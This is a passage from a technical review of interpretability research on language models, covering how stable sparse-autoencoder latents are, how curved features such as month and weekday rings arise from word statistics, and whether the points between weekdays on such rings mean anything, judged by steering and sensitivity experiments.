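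About 52% of latents were *stable*, with a match in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were *unstable*, with a match in at most 5%. The unstable share fell with longer training but levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

These shares also depend on the SAE's design. At a similar level of sparsity, the older penalty-based kind had 81% stable latents and almost no unstable ones, but it explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. In TopK SAEs, the unstable share rose from 5% with 32 active latents to 12% with 80. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a larger effect: about 64% of latents were stable with 64 active, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. The experimenter chooses how many latents are active, and this choice partly determines how much of the dictionary is reproducible.

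The unstable latents seem to matter less for the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because the unstable ones fire so rarely, and this still damaged predictions much less than removing the stable ones. Unstable latents were also more often about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, against 11% for stable latents.

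The unstable latents from one run still occupy nearly the same lower-dimensional region of the space as those from another, so they aren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 planted features had their own directions and 20 shared a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs had found the shared plane but divided it up differently from run to run. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

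Stability also distinguishes a trained model from a random one better than automatic descriptions do. When the team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, although many latents still had good descriptions. A latent that reappears across runs therefore probably reflects something the model has learned. It might still misrepresent what the model learned, because if absorbing "animal" into "dog" lowers the loss, the same error may appear in every run.

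### What happens to a curve

An SAE has only straight directions from which to rebuild a curved feature. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways this can turn out:

- **Capture:** the same small group of latents fires for every point on the curve, and together their directions span the space that contains it.
- **Shattering:** each latent covers its own stretch of the curve, with little overlap.
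- **Dilution:** many overlapping latents fire at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

To see when each occurs, they built artificial activations in 128 dimensions from 48 known shapes, with six versions each of eight kinds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on these activations, varying how many latents could be active. With very few active latents, the shapes shattered. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four, and with more than that the shapes became increasingly diluted. So whether a circle looks like one unit or many can depend on how many active latents the experimenter allows.

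On real activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the team tried five SAE designs, with between 64 and 256 active latents, and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. These SAEs diluted the shapes. When the inputs were years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on years with a particular final digit and others that followed the decade. When the inputs were weekdays, TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, while the penalty-based SAE divided it with straight cuts. Because the borders between latents changed with the design, they evidently come from the SAE and not from Llama.

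The shape can still be recovered afterwards from which latents fire together. Let $a_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't. Bhalla and colleagues fit a formula from the physics of magnets, the *Ising model*, to the probability of each pattern of activity:

$$\log p(a) = \text{constant} + \sum_i b_i a_i + \sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\, a_i a_j$$

The numbers $b_i$ account for how often each latent fires overall. After accounting for all the other latents, a positive $c_{ij}$ means two latents tend to fire together, and a negative one means they tend to exclude each other. Either can indicate a shared shape. Latents that jointly span a circle's plane fire together, while latents for Monday and Thursday rarely do.

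On the artificial data, the groups found this way matched the planted shapes. In Llama, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels. It also found one the team hadn't known about, for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle in GPT-2 by grouping latents by the similarity of their directions, but that approach did not separate colours, days and temperatures here. The comparison was small, with three latents for each shape. Bhalla and colleagues regard recovery after the fact as an unreliable workaround.

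Curves would also explain some other problems with SAEs. A circle has no natural starting point, so two training runs may divide it differently and be equally right. Steering with a single latent may work badly because it pushes the activation in a straight line, off the curve.

If curves are common, they should affect how quickly SAEs improve as their dictionaries grow. For a fixed number of active latents, researchers have described an SAE's error $L$ with a formula of the form

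$$L = A\,n^{-\alpha} + B$$

where $n$ is the number of latents, $\alpha$ sets how fast the error falls, and $B$ is a floor that no dictionary size can remove. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, fitted the falling part of this curve at each of the 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, using 844 publicly released SAEs. They could predict $\alpha$ from measures of the activations' geometry, and depth in the model alone did not explain its variation reliably. The measures included curvature and *intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent ways an activation can vary locally. In a separate experiment with 150 artificial shapes, a higher intrinsic dimension slowed the improvement, and more curvature left a larger error at the largest dictionary size.

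The artificial shapes are better evidence than the Gemma results, because most Gemma layers had SAEs in too few sizes to estimate the floor. A layer's intrinsic dimension would also be higher if more ordinary one-dimensional features were active at once, so its link with $\alpha$ could exist without any curved features.

### Steering and the simple baselines

Steering tests whether a latent affects behaviour, and SAEs appeared to do poorly at it in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models from the existing labels of SAE latents. It steered the models towards each concept while they answered ordinary instructions. A language model then scored the answers for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept.

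Simply asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than even *difference in means*, which takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. SAEs were also worse than difference in means at detecting concepts.

Prompting's win is weak evidence about whether latents are the model's units, because developers train these models to follow prompts. The loss to difference in means is harder to reconcile with latents being the model's units. Both methods steer along a single direction, so a latent that matched the model's direction for a concept should do about as well. But difference in means is computed from labelled examples of the concept it will be tested on, while the latents' labels were a language model's guesses. If many of those labels were wrong, the benchmark partly measured how well the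 latents were labelled.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried better labels. They took posts that users had tagged with topics such as "baseball" on 11 Stack Exchange forums, and looked for latents whose activity matched a tag. For each forum, they kept the 50 best matches that passed a quick check for effects on the output, and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. The latents scored below prompting, but on several forums they roughly matched the 2025 benchmark's score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights.

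This isn't a like-for-like comparison, because the LoRA figure comes from different concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, so they may be easier. Jørgensen and Hansen also selected a few hundred latents from dictionaries of about 131,000. The more useful finding is that these latents usually pushed the model's writing towards their labelled topic. Leaving out the check for effects on the output made only a modest difference, so a good match between a latent and a topic was often enough to predict what steering with it would do.

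Detection has improved less. The new design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beat its rivals on a standard set of probing tasks but gained only slightly on a broader collection of 113 datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues had used that collection to argue that SAE latents offer little advantage.

SAEs are more useful when researchers don't know what to look for, since probes and difference in means both need a named concept, and a latent can be a good clue even if it isn't one of the model's units. In the study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, the team learned from latents which quantities to look for. Bhalla and colleagues mention a similar use in biology, where SAEs helped identify candidate disease markers that a model of epigenetic data had learned.

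### What a latent is evidence for

On the scale that Shi and colleagues use, a latent with a convincing description reaches only the first two levels: something in the activation tracks the property, and a simple readout can detect it. Attributing this to training requires a comparison with an untrained model. To reach the third level, where the analysis has found the feature's actual direction, the latent must at least reappear in SAEs with different random starts and designs, and even then it could be wrong because of absorption.

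Replacing an activation with the SAE's reconstruction tests the fourth level, but only for the dictionary as a whole. The reconstruction can be accurate even if its division into latents is arbitrary, as when different SAE runs divide the same circle in different places. Steering can show that a direction affects behaviour, but to show that the model itself computes with that direction, researchers have to trace the parts of the model that read it, as the Haiku study did for the counting curve.

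The size of a dictionary is poor evidence for superposition, because the experimenter chooses it. The number of stable latents is better evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues' 52% comes to about 8,550 stable latents in a GPT-2 residual stream with 768 dimensions. But if splitting inflated that number as much as it did for the months in Mistral, where 77 latents corresponded to 8 subspaces, only about 890 separate features would remain, which is close to the number of dimensions. The SAE argument for superposition therefore depends on most features splitting much less than the months do.

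## Whether the geometry comes from the statistics of text

Mistral 7B and other language models with different designs arrange the months in a ring. All of them learned from text in which "January" appears near "February" more often than near "July". *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that counts of how often words appear near each other are enough to produce the ring, the curve for years and the map-like layout of places.

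Their theory concerns *word embeddings*, which are much simpler than transformers. A method such as word2vec gives each word a single fixed vector, learned only from how often words appear near each other. The result is a look-up table with no layers and no mechanism for calculations such as adding two months to a date.

### How twelve months make a circle

The theory starts from a table with a row and a column for every word. The entry for words $i$ and $j$ is

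$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding the two words close together, and $P_i P_j$ is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. The entry is 0 for unrelated words, 1 for words that meet three times as often as chance, and never more than 2. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that methods like word2vec learn vectors whose dot products approximate these entries, as closely as the number of dimensions allows.

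Suppose that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that months $d$ apart have the entry $C(d)$. January and February then have the same entry as November and December, and so do December and January, because the calendar wraps around. Karkada and colleagues call this *translation symmetry*. Each row of the 12-by-12 table is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front, which makes the table a *circulant* matrix.

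The principal components of the month vectors come from the table's eigenvectors, the lists of twelve numbers that the table only rescales. For a circulant table these are waves. Take the wave $\cos(2\pi k n/12)$, which completes $k$ cycles in a year, and multiply it by the row for month $m$:

$$\sum_d C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k(m+d)}{12} = \Big[\sum_d C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k d}{12}\Big]\cos\frac{2\pi k m}{12}$$

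The sums run over all twelve offsets. The two sides are equal because $C(d) = C(-d)$, so the months $d$ before and $d$ after month $m$ together contribute a multiple of month $m$'s own value. The bracket is the same for every month, so it is the wave's eigenvalue, $\lambda_k$. The sine wave with the same $k$ has the same eigenvalue, and the pair gives month $m$ the coordinates

$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_k}{6}}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k m}{12},\; \sin\frac{2\pi k m}{12}\right)$$

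For $k = 1$, these are twelve evenly spaced points on a circle, in calendar order.

If $C(0)$ is 1 and $C$ halves with each extra month, then $\lambda_1$ is about 1.98, $\lambda_2$ about 0.98 and $\lambda_3$ about 0.61. The yearly wave is the largest, so PCA finds the circle first. The twice-yearly wave bends the circle out of its plane into a saddle.

Counts from real text come close to this symmetry. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) used 17 million words of Wikipedia and found eigenvalues of 2.17 and 1.59 for the first pair, and 0.88 and 0.76 for the second. With perfect symmetry, the two eigenvalues in each pair would be equal. The average for each interval explained 87% of the variance in the table's entries, and neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart, close to the predicted 30. They first had to discard about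 five in six uses of "may", most of which were the verb.

For the months to form a circle in calendar order, the table must be symmetric and nearby months must appear together more often than distant ones. If every pair of months appeared together equally often, the table would still be circulant, but all the waves would have the same eigenvalue, and the months would spread out over eleven dimensions. In Storan and colleagues' study of chords in 371 Bach chorales, the counts have the same kind of symmetry, since they are nearly unchanged if every chord moves up by a semitone. But the largest wave completes five cycles per octave, so neighbours on the circle are chords a fifth apart rather than a semitone apart, which gives the circle of fifths from music theory.

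### Open curves for years and readable maps

Years don't wrap around. According to Karkada and colleagues, the entries for two years fall off roughly exponentially with the time between them, and the components are again waves, but they don't fit a whole number of times into the range. The first completes between half a cycle and a full one, so the earliest and latest years get opposite values and the ends of the curve can't meet. Later components have shorter wavelengths and add ripples, like those in the curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia, the curve for 1700 to 2020 has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss them that those years break the symmetry.

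The same waves explain why a linear probe can read a date or a location from points that don't lie on a straight line. A probe can add up waves to approximate a straight line, as a Fourier series does. For positions $x$ between −1 and 1,

$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin \pi x - \tfrac{1}{2}\sin 2\pi x + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3\pi x - \dots\right)$$

The first term captures 61% of the variance in position, and the first five capture 89%. Places have two coordinates, but nearby places also tend to appear together, so their leading components vary slowly across the map. A probe can combine these components in the same way, but it needs more of them. In the simplest version of the theory, halving the squared error means roughly doubling the number of components for dates and quadrupling it for places.

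### From word counts to language models

Karkada and colleagues examined Google's Gemma 2 2B to see whether any of this carries over to transformers. They gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and plotted the activations at the last token. The months formed a ring and the years an open curve, much as predicted. For 48 US states, the leading components varied slowly across the map, both in Gemma and in EmbeddingGemma, a related model that turns whole texts into vectors.

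The agreement is good, but the researchers judged it mostly from plots, and there are exceptions that come from how Gemma handles text. Gemma processes years digit by digit, so its activations for 1735 and 1835 are more alike than their distance in time would suggest. For the states, the researchers set aside the largest component because it mainly separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest. When the prompt was only the name of a month, "May" was out of place at every layer, but with the full sentence it moved towards its place on the ring over successive layers. A word embedding can't do this, because it has one vector for both the month and the verb.

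Karkada and colleagues tested whether the ring depends only on sentences that mention two months. They simulated deleting all such sentences by setting every month–month entry in the table to zero, the value for unrelated words. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months (excluding "May") still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the original values of the zeroed entries.

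Other words had supplied the missing information. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so the time of year acts as a hidden variable that affects many words at once. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deletion changes only 144 entries. Embeddings with far fewer dimensions than words therefore keep the waves and lose the effect of the deletion. In a smaller test, ten seasonal words were enough to restore the ring of months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

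This makes it unlikely that the ring depends on a few special sentences. But the team edited a table of counts rather than retraining a language model on edited text, so nobody knows whether a transformer's ring would be equally robust.

### Superposition with real words

The deletion test and superposition both depend on compression. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) brings the two together. It uses the small network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which compresses its features and rebuilds them, but replaces the artificial features with words from Wikipedia. Each input is a *bag of words*, a list of zeros and ones that records which of 10,000 common words appear in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. The researchers still know every feature, but the features are correlated as words are in real text.

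Interference between independent features is only noise, so training pushes their directions apart, forming the polygons seen in the toy models. When features are correlated, interference can help, because the other words in a passage are evidence about whether a given word is present.

For example, the network should output 1 for "Christmas" whenever the word is in the passage, but it outputs only 0.2 when "Christmas" is the only word. Adding "December" raises the output because the two words' directions partly align. If all twelve months are present, their contributions almost cancel, so a passage about the calendar doesn't falsely activate the "Christmas" output. The network can hardly reconstruct "Beatles" from that word alone, but other words improved the result in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". When a similar passage doesn't mention the Beatles, the ReLU and a negative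 bias suppress the false signal.

*Weight decay*, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, favours this arrangement. If every feature must be readable without help from the others, each direction needs a length of about 1, and the sum for $d$ features is about $d$. If the network instead keeps only the $m$ directions along which the data vary most, the sum is $m$. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, this reduces the penalty to a tenth. In the extreme case, twelve features always vary together as a single yearly wave, and two dimensions are enough to store them. Each direction then has a squared length of one sixth, so each feature supplies one sixth of its own reconstruction and the other eleven supply the rest.

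Words on similar subjects formed clusters when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the team added weight decay. The months formed a ring in a network with 1,000 dimensions, and a linear decoder recovered them with an $R^2$ of 0.98.

Helpful interference adds to the older account of superposition without replacing it. In a network with 800 dimensions, 522 of the most frequent words could be read linearly, while 4,073 others needed the ReLU. In a test with twelve artificial "months", the network arranged the months in a ring when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions it used opposite pairs, as in the original toy models, and with twelve it gave each month its own perpendicular direction. The ring therefore depends on both correlated features and a shortage of dimensions.

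Elhage and colleagues had also tried correlated features in the original toy models, but only in small groups. Their data had no pattern like the seasons, where a few directions capture much of the variation across many features.

These results weaken one argument for multi-dimensional features. Each word in Prieto and colleagues' data is a one-dimensional feature, either present or absent, and the ring appears only because the network compresses these features. The test that Engels and colleagues used for irreducible features depends only on how the activations are distributed, so it can't distinguish a single circular feature from twelve overlapping one-dimensional ones.

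### The large-scale layout of SAE latents

Correlated features also help to explain the results of an earlier survey of SAE latents. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) described patterns in the directions of latents in Gemma 2 2B at three scales, and said they had not explained why the patterns form.

At the smallest scale, they looked for parallelograms, in which the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen". They found mostly noise among the latents. Parallelograms appeared only in the model's own activations, after the team removed irrelevant directions such as one for word length. They removed these with linear discriminant analysis, which uses labels for which word pairs share a relation, so some improvement was to be expected.

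Word counts can also produce parallelograms, as Korchinski and colleagues showed in work that Karkada and colleagues build on. Suppose that sex and royalty independently affect which words appear near a given word, and give each word a value of 1 or −1 on each attribute. If the table entry for words $a$ and $b$ is $\beta_1 a_1 b_1 + \beta_2 a_2 b_2$, then the dot product of the vectors $(\sqrt{\beta_1}\,a_1, \sqrt{\beta_2}\,a_2)$ and $(\sqrt{\beta_1}\,b_1, \sqrt{\beta_2}\,b_2)$ reproduces it exactly, and the four words lie at the corners of a rectangle. Other differences between the words, such as their length, distort the shape.

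At the middle scale, Li and colleagues grouped about 16,000 latents by how often they fired in the same stretch of 256 tokens, without using their directions. With three groups, one was most active on code and mathematics, one on chats and other short texts, and one on scientific papers. Latents in the same group also tended to point in similar directions. The match with a grouping based on direction alone was 954 standard deviations above chance, which rules out luck but doesn't measure how close the match was.

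The original toy models have independent features, so they give no reason to expect these groups, but Prieto and colleagues' network produces something similar. SAEs may exaggerate the effect, because if an SAE splits one feature into many latents, those latents will point in similar directions and fire in similar documents, whatever the model does.

At the largest scale, the cloud of latent directions is uneven, with variance that falls off as a power law from one principal component to the next, most steeply in the middle layers. Features that share a few main directions of variation would produce an uneven cloud, but neither theory predicts the power law or explains why it is steepest in the middle layers. The pattern is much weaker in the activations themselves, so part of it may come from the SAE.

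### What a ring is evidence of

Word embeddings arrange the months in a ring even though they can't calculate anything, so finding the same ring in a language model isn't evidence that the model adds months by moving around it.

The same reasoning applies to other shapes. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for places and historical figures, using fixed word vectors in place of a language model's activations:

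| Vectors | Coordinates of places ($R^2$) | Year of death ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 0.50–0.59 | 0.42–0.57 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 0.87 | 0.78 |

Fixed vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which don't confuse places that share a name, reached 0.79 for places and 0.80 for year of death on the items they covered. The probes could use spelling as a clue, because the vectors for eastern places were closer to those for British forms such as "learnt" and "organising".

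Most of Llama's advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. It also ordered places within a country better than the word vectors did, but still not well. Barenholtz concludes only that a successful probe can't show that Llama has a map, not that it lacks one.

Many models represent numbers partly by waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. These waves may come from the statistics of text, although they look like parts of a method for arithmetic. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports the same periods in classical word embeddings, and even in the raw frequencies of number tokens in text.

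Fixed word vectors can't explain all of the geometry, however, because some of it changes with the prompt. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) found that most of the seven large open models they tested place stars and constellations on a sphere that matches the night sky. The sphere was prominent when the prompt asked what lies close to an object in the sky, and weak when it asked about something else, such as the object's age.

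Storan and colleagues found a rough version of this sphere in word counts from four stargazing guides, but no trace of it in a general sample of Wikipedia. They had chosen the four from 24 astronomy books because the word counts in those four tracked distances in the sky, so some resemblance was likely. Still, the results are consistent with a model that learns different statistics from different kinds of text and uses the prompt to choose among them.

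The sky example also shows that a model can recall facts accurately even when the matching geometry is faint. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had by far the faintest sphere, but it placed over 70% of the objects within one degree of their true positions when asked directly for coordinates.

This evidence about where the shapes come from doesn't show whether models use them. A model that picks up a ring from word counts early in training could later learn to calculate with it. Karkada and colleagues themselves say that representations matter because models exploit their geometry. Word counts also can't explain why moving an activation around the weekday circle changes Mistral's answer. Haiku's character count isn't a word, so it has no row in a table of word counts, and Haiku's attention heads have to build the curve that represents it.

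Some shapes form because a computation requires them. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after division by 113. Each pair of numbers appeared only once in the data, so no two numbers appeared together more often than any others, but the network still arranged them in circles. It got 94% of the answers right when the team kept only the directions for the relevant sines and cosines, and 3% when they removed only those directions. A second network, which learned the compass direction from one US city to another, formed a map in the same way.

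Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape matches the pattern in which its features occur together. If it doesn't, as in these two networks, the task probably produced the shape. The check is inconclusive for months and weekdays, because word counts predict a ring whether or not the model calculates with it.

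## Whether the points between the weekdays mean anything

A plot of a model's weekday activations shows seven clusters, and researchers draw the circle through them. A point on the circle halfway between Monday and Tuesday might represent midnight, doubt about which of the two days it is, or nothing. Word counts can explain why the seven days form a circle, but not whether the points between them mean anything.

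If the angle is a continuous variable, some texts should produce activations between the weekdays, and moving an activation steadily around the ring should change the model's behaviour gradually, through meaningful intermediate values. If the model has seven separate states, ordinary text should produce no activations between the weekdays, and the same movement should change behaviour little near each day and abruptly partway to the next.

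### "Very early" and "very late"

Engels and colleagues reported evidence for both accounts in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. In most of their plots, the days were at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbouring days. They then gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and plotted the layer 30 activations in the plane of the unmodified weekdays. "Very early" shifted each day towards the day before, and "very late" shifted it towards the day after. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects.

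One would expect this if the ring represented time. But the team only inspected plots. It didn't try phrases unrelated to time for comparison or test whether the shifts affected Mistral's output.

### Steering along a fitted curve

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares the ring with the model's answers. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" At layer 28 of 32, they averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages.

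They did the same for the outputs. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other words. The distance between two outputs $p$ and $q$ is

$$d(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

which is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs with no possible answer in common. The outputs form a loop too, because when the model answers "Friday", most of the remaining probability goes to Thursday and Saturday.

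The team then checked whether values that are far apart in the activations are also far apart in the outputs. Besides weekdays and months, it used letters ("What letter comes four letters after M?") and people's ages. The table gives the correlation with distance along the output curve.

| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
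| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The curve is clearly a much better guide to the outputs for ages than straight lines are. The 0.99 correlation for weekdays is less impressive than it looks, because if the days were evenly spaced on both loops, any two days would be the same number of steps apart on each, and the correlation would be exactly 1 whatever lay between the days.

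Steering gives more direct evidence. The team replaced the activation with 50 points along a path from one day to another. Along the curve, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday. Along a straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which the team calls "teleportation", and near the middle an unrelated word was sometimes more likely than any day. The outputs' total distance from the output curve, summed over the whole path, was 0.34 for curved paths and 0.93 for straight ones.

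The team also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would move the outputs along their own curve. The resulting path resembled the activation curve, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42 for a straight line.

These results show that steering across the middle of the ring works badly, but not that the points between the weekdays mean anything. Halfway between Wednesday and Thursday, the model gives both answers some probability, as it might if the activation were a blend of two separate states. Goodfire's plain account of its own work, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, describes the data as seven clusters and the curve as a path fitted to them.

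Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, build on this method but do not claim that a true smooth curve exists, calling their data "finite and clustered". They point out that the earlier method requires the researcher to put the days in order and to decide to close the loop. Their method learns a path from output distances without either step. On the same measure of distance from the output curve, it did twelve times better than its rivals for weekdays, but worse for letters and ages. The fitted curve is therefore not the only smooth route from one day to another.

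A later benchmark, *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), steered models with points sampled anywhere on such curves, including between the days, and checked whether the output stayed on the concept. Steering along the curve was competitive with the best alternatives. But a point between Monday and Tuesday can pass this test if the model writes about either day, so the benchmark can't settle the matter either.

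### Seven spokes

In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the gaps directly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the same kind of curve through seven averages, but used sentences with no arithmetic, such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They steered the activation at the day's name in layer 2 and measured the effect at the final full stop.

As the team moved around the ring in equal steps, the output probabilities and the activation at layer 28 hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. This contrast grew from layer to layer, so it does not arise only when the model turns its last activation into words. When the team steered at layer 28 instead, the outputs changed much more smoothly.

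The team also mapped how sensitive the model is to small changes at each position. The measure is the size of the *Jacobian* $J$, a table in which the entry $J_{ij}$ gives the rate at which coordinate $i$ at layer 28 changes with coordinate $j$ at layer 2:

$$\lVert J \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} J_{ij}^2}$$

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes large regions in which small changes to an activation barely affect the output, with sharp boundaries between them. These regions are absent in models with random weights, emerge during training, and appear to correspond to differences in meaning. Low sensitivity to such changes is therefore a sign, though not proof, that an activation is of a kind the model normally produces.

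Gupta and colleagues computed the sensitivity at 56 angles and 17 distances from the ring's centre. It had a minimum at each of the seven days. These minima extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes, with more sensitive regions between them. The next table shows how many times more sensitive the models were between the days than at them, for changes in different directions.

| Model | Along the ring | Towards or away from the centre | At right angles to the ring | All directions together |
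|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.39 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The difference over all directions is small, at 12% in Llama. The large effect is along the ring, the direction that matters for whether the angle works as a continuous variable, but even this effect is modest in GPT-2 XL.

The steps might arise only because the model's vocabulary has seven words for the days. To check, the team removed the weekday words from the output before measuring how much it changed. The effect shrank substantially, but the seven peaks remained. The words whose scores rose and fell most regularly seven times per turn were unrelated to weekdays, and their output vectors were no closer to the weekday vectors than those of random words.

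The steps show how later layers treat a position on the ring, but they would also appear if layer 2 held a continuous variable that later layers rounded to the nearest day. The team therefore looked in three ways for an ordinary input that puts an activation between two weekdays.

### Clock times, doubts and web pages

The most obvious possibility is that the points between the weekdays represent times of day. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, so if the ring were a continuous week, midnight should lie halfway between two days, about 22 to 30 degrees from each. In sentences of the form "It was 7pm on Monday", early times shifted the activation towards the day before and late times towards the day after, as in Mistral. But no clock time shifted it by more than 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty" produced shifts of similar size.

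Llama does represent the time of day, but 99.8% of the variation between its average activations for different hours lay outside the plane of the ring.

The team then tested whether the small shift along the ring has any effect. It used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour that Llama predicted. Moving the activation up to halfway towards the next or previous day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of the same size along the "late minus early" direction, with its component along the ring removed, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. This is strong evidence against interpreting the angle as time of day.

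The points between the weekdays might instead represent uncertainty. The team wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying the two days and how strongly the sentence favoured one of them. It read the layer 28 activation at each sentence's final full stop.

In a simple blend, an equal mixture of Monday and Wednesday would point in Tuesday's direction, at about 62% of the ring's radius if the ring were a perfect circle. Instead, the activations stayed near Monday's or Wednesday's spoke and moved towards the centre as the sentence became less certain. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 of the ring's radius to 0.43, while the angle from the nearest spoke hardly changed. The team analysed the two groups separately because averaging all the activations could have given a misleading point near Tuesday.

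Five other ways of expressing doubt, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern. But the two groups separated cleanly only for days two or three apart. The spokes for neighbouring days were too close together, so the test is weakest for the gaps in dispute.

Finally, the team collected 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. It used about a third of them to find the plane of the ring and tested the other 32,799. At first sight, the activations also fall in the gaps between days. Those for a single day were spread over a typical distance of 0.65 ring radii, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart.

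Most of this spread came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. When the team replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven activations, the spread fell to 0.23 and the points formed seven clusters with gaps between them. If a context had rotated the ring, the rotation would still have been visible, because subtracting an average moves the points without rotating them. However, a later layer receives the activation without this subtraction, so these two coordinates alone don't reliably identify the day, and the layer presumably uses others too.

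Gupta and colleagues say that nobody fully understands what causes regions of low sensitivity, or whether they reliably mark natural activations. Their fitted curve might also miss the path that real intermediate activations would take, in which case the high sensitivity between the days would partly result from a poor fit. They also studied only weekdays, and a concept with just seven values is especially likely to have separate states.

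### How both sets of results can be right

Wurgaft and colleagues steered at the position where Llama gives its answer, in a late layer, while Gupta and colleagues steered the day named in the text, in an early layer, so the two teams changed different variables.

On the arithmetic questions, steering the day in the question produced the right new answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but never from about layer 22 onward. Steering at the answer position never worked before layer 18, but worked 83% of the time by layer 31. The answer position doesn't contain an answer in the early layers, but by layer 28 it does, and the model no longer depends on the day in the question.

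The number of remaining layers also matters. From layer 28, an activation has only a short way to go before the model converts it into logits. If the logit of "Thursday" minus the logit of "Wednesday" is $g$, then the probability of "Thursday", considering only these two answers, is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

This changes smoothly as $g$ rises, even if the model has no state between Wednesday and Thursday. An activation changed at layer 2 still passes through most of the model's layers, and each one can move it a little closer to the nearest day.

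The choice of prompt mattered less. In the arithmetic questions, the seven weekdays receive about 74% of the probability at the answer position, compared with 2% at the end of the sentences about trains. Gupta and colleagues had avoided the arithmetic questions because the narrow choice of answers might create steps. When they did use them, they found steps after steering the day at layer 2 and a smooth change after steering the answer at layer 28, so both papers' measurements remain valid. The smooth change reflects how the last few layers divide probability between answers, and it is poor evidence that the weekday ring is a continuous variable earlier in the model.

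### Quantities that really are continuous

Some curves do have meaningful points between the ones that researchers used to find them. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one roughly matched the distribution. The model had in effect estimated the distribution's mean and spread, both of which can take any value in a range.

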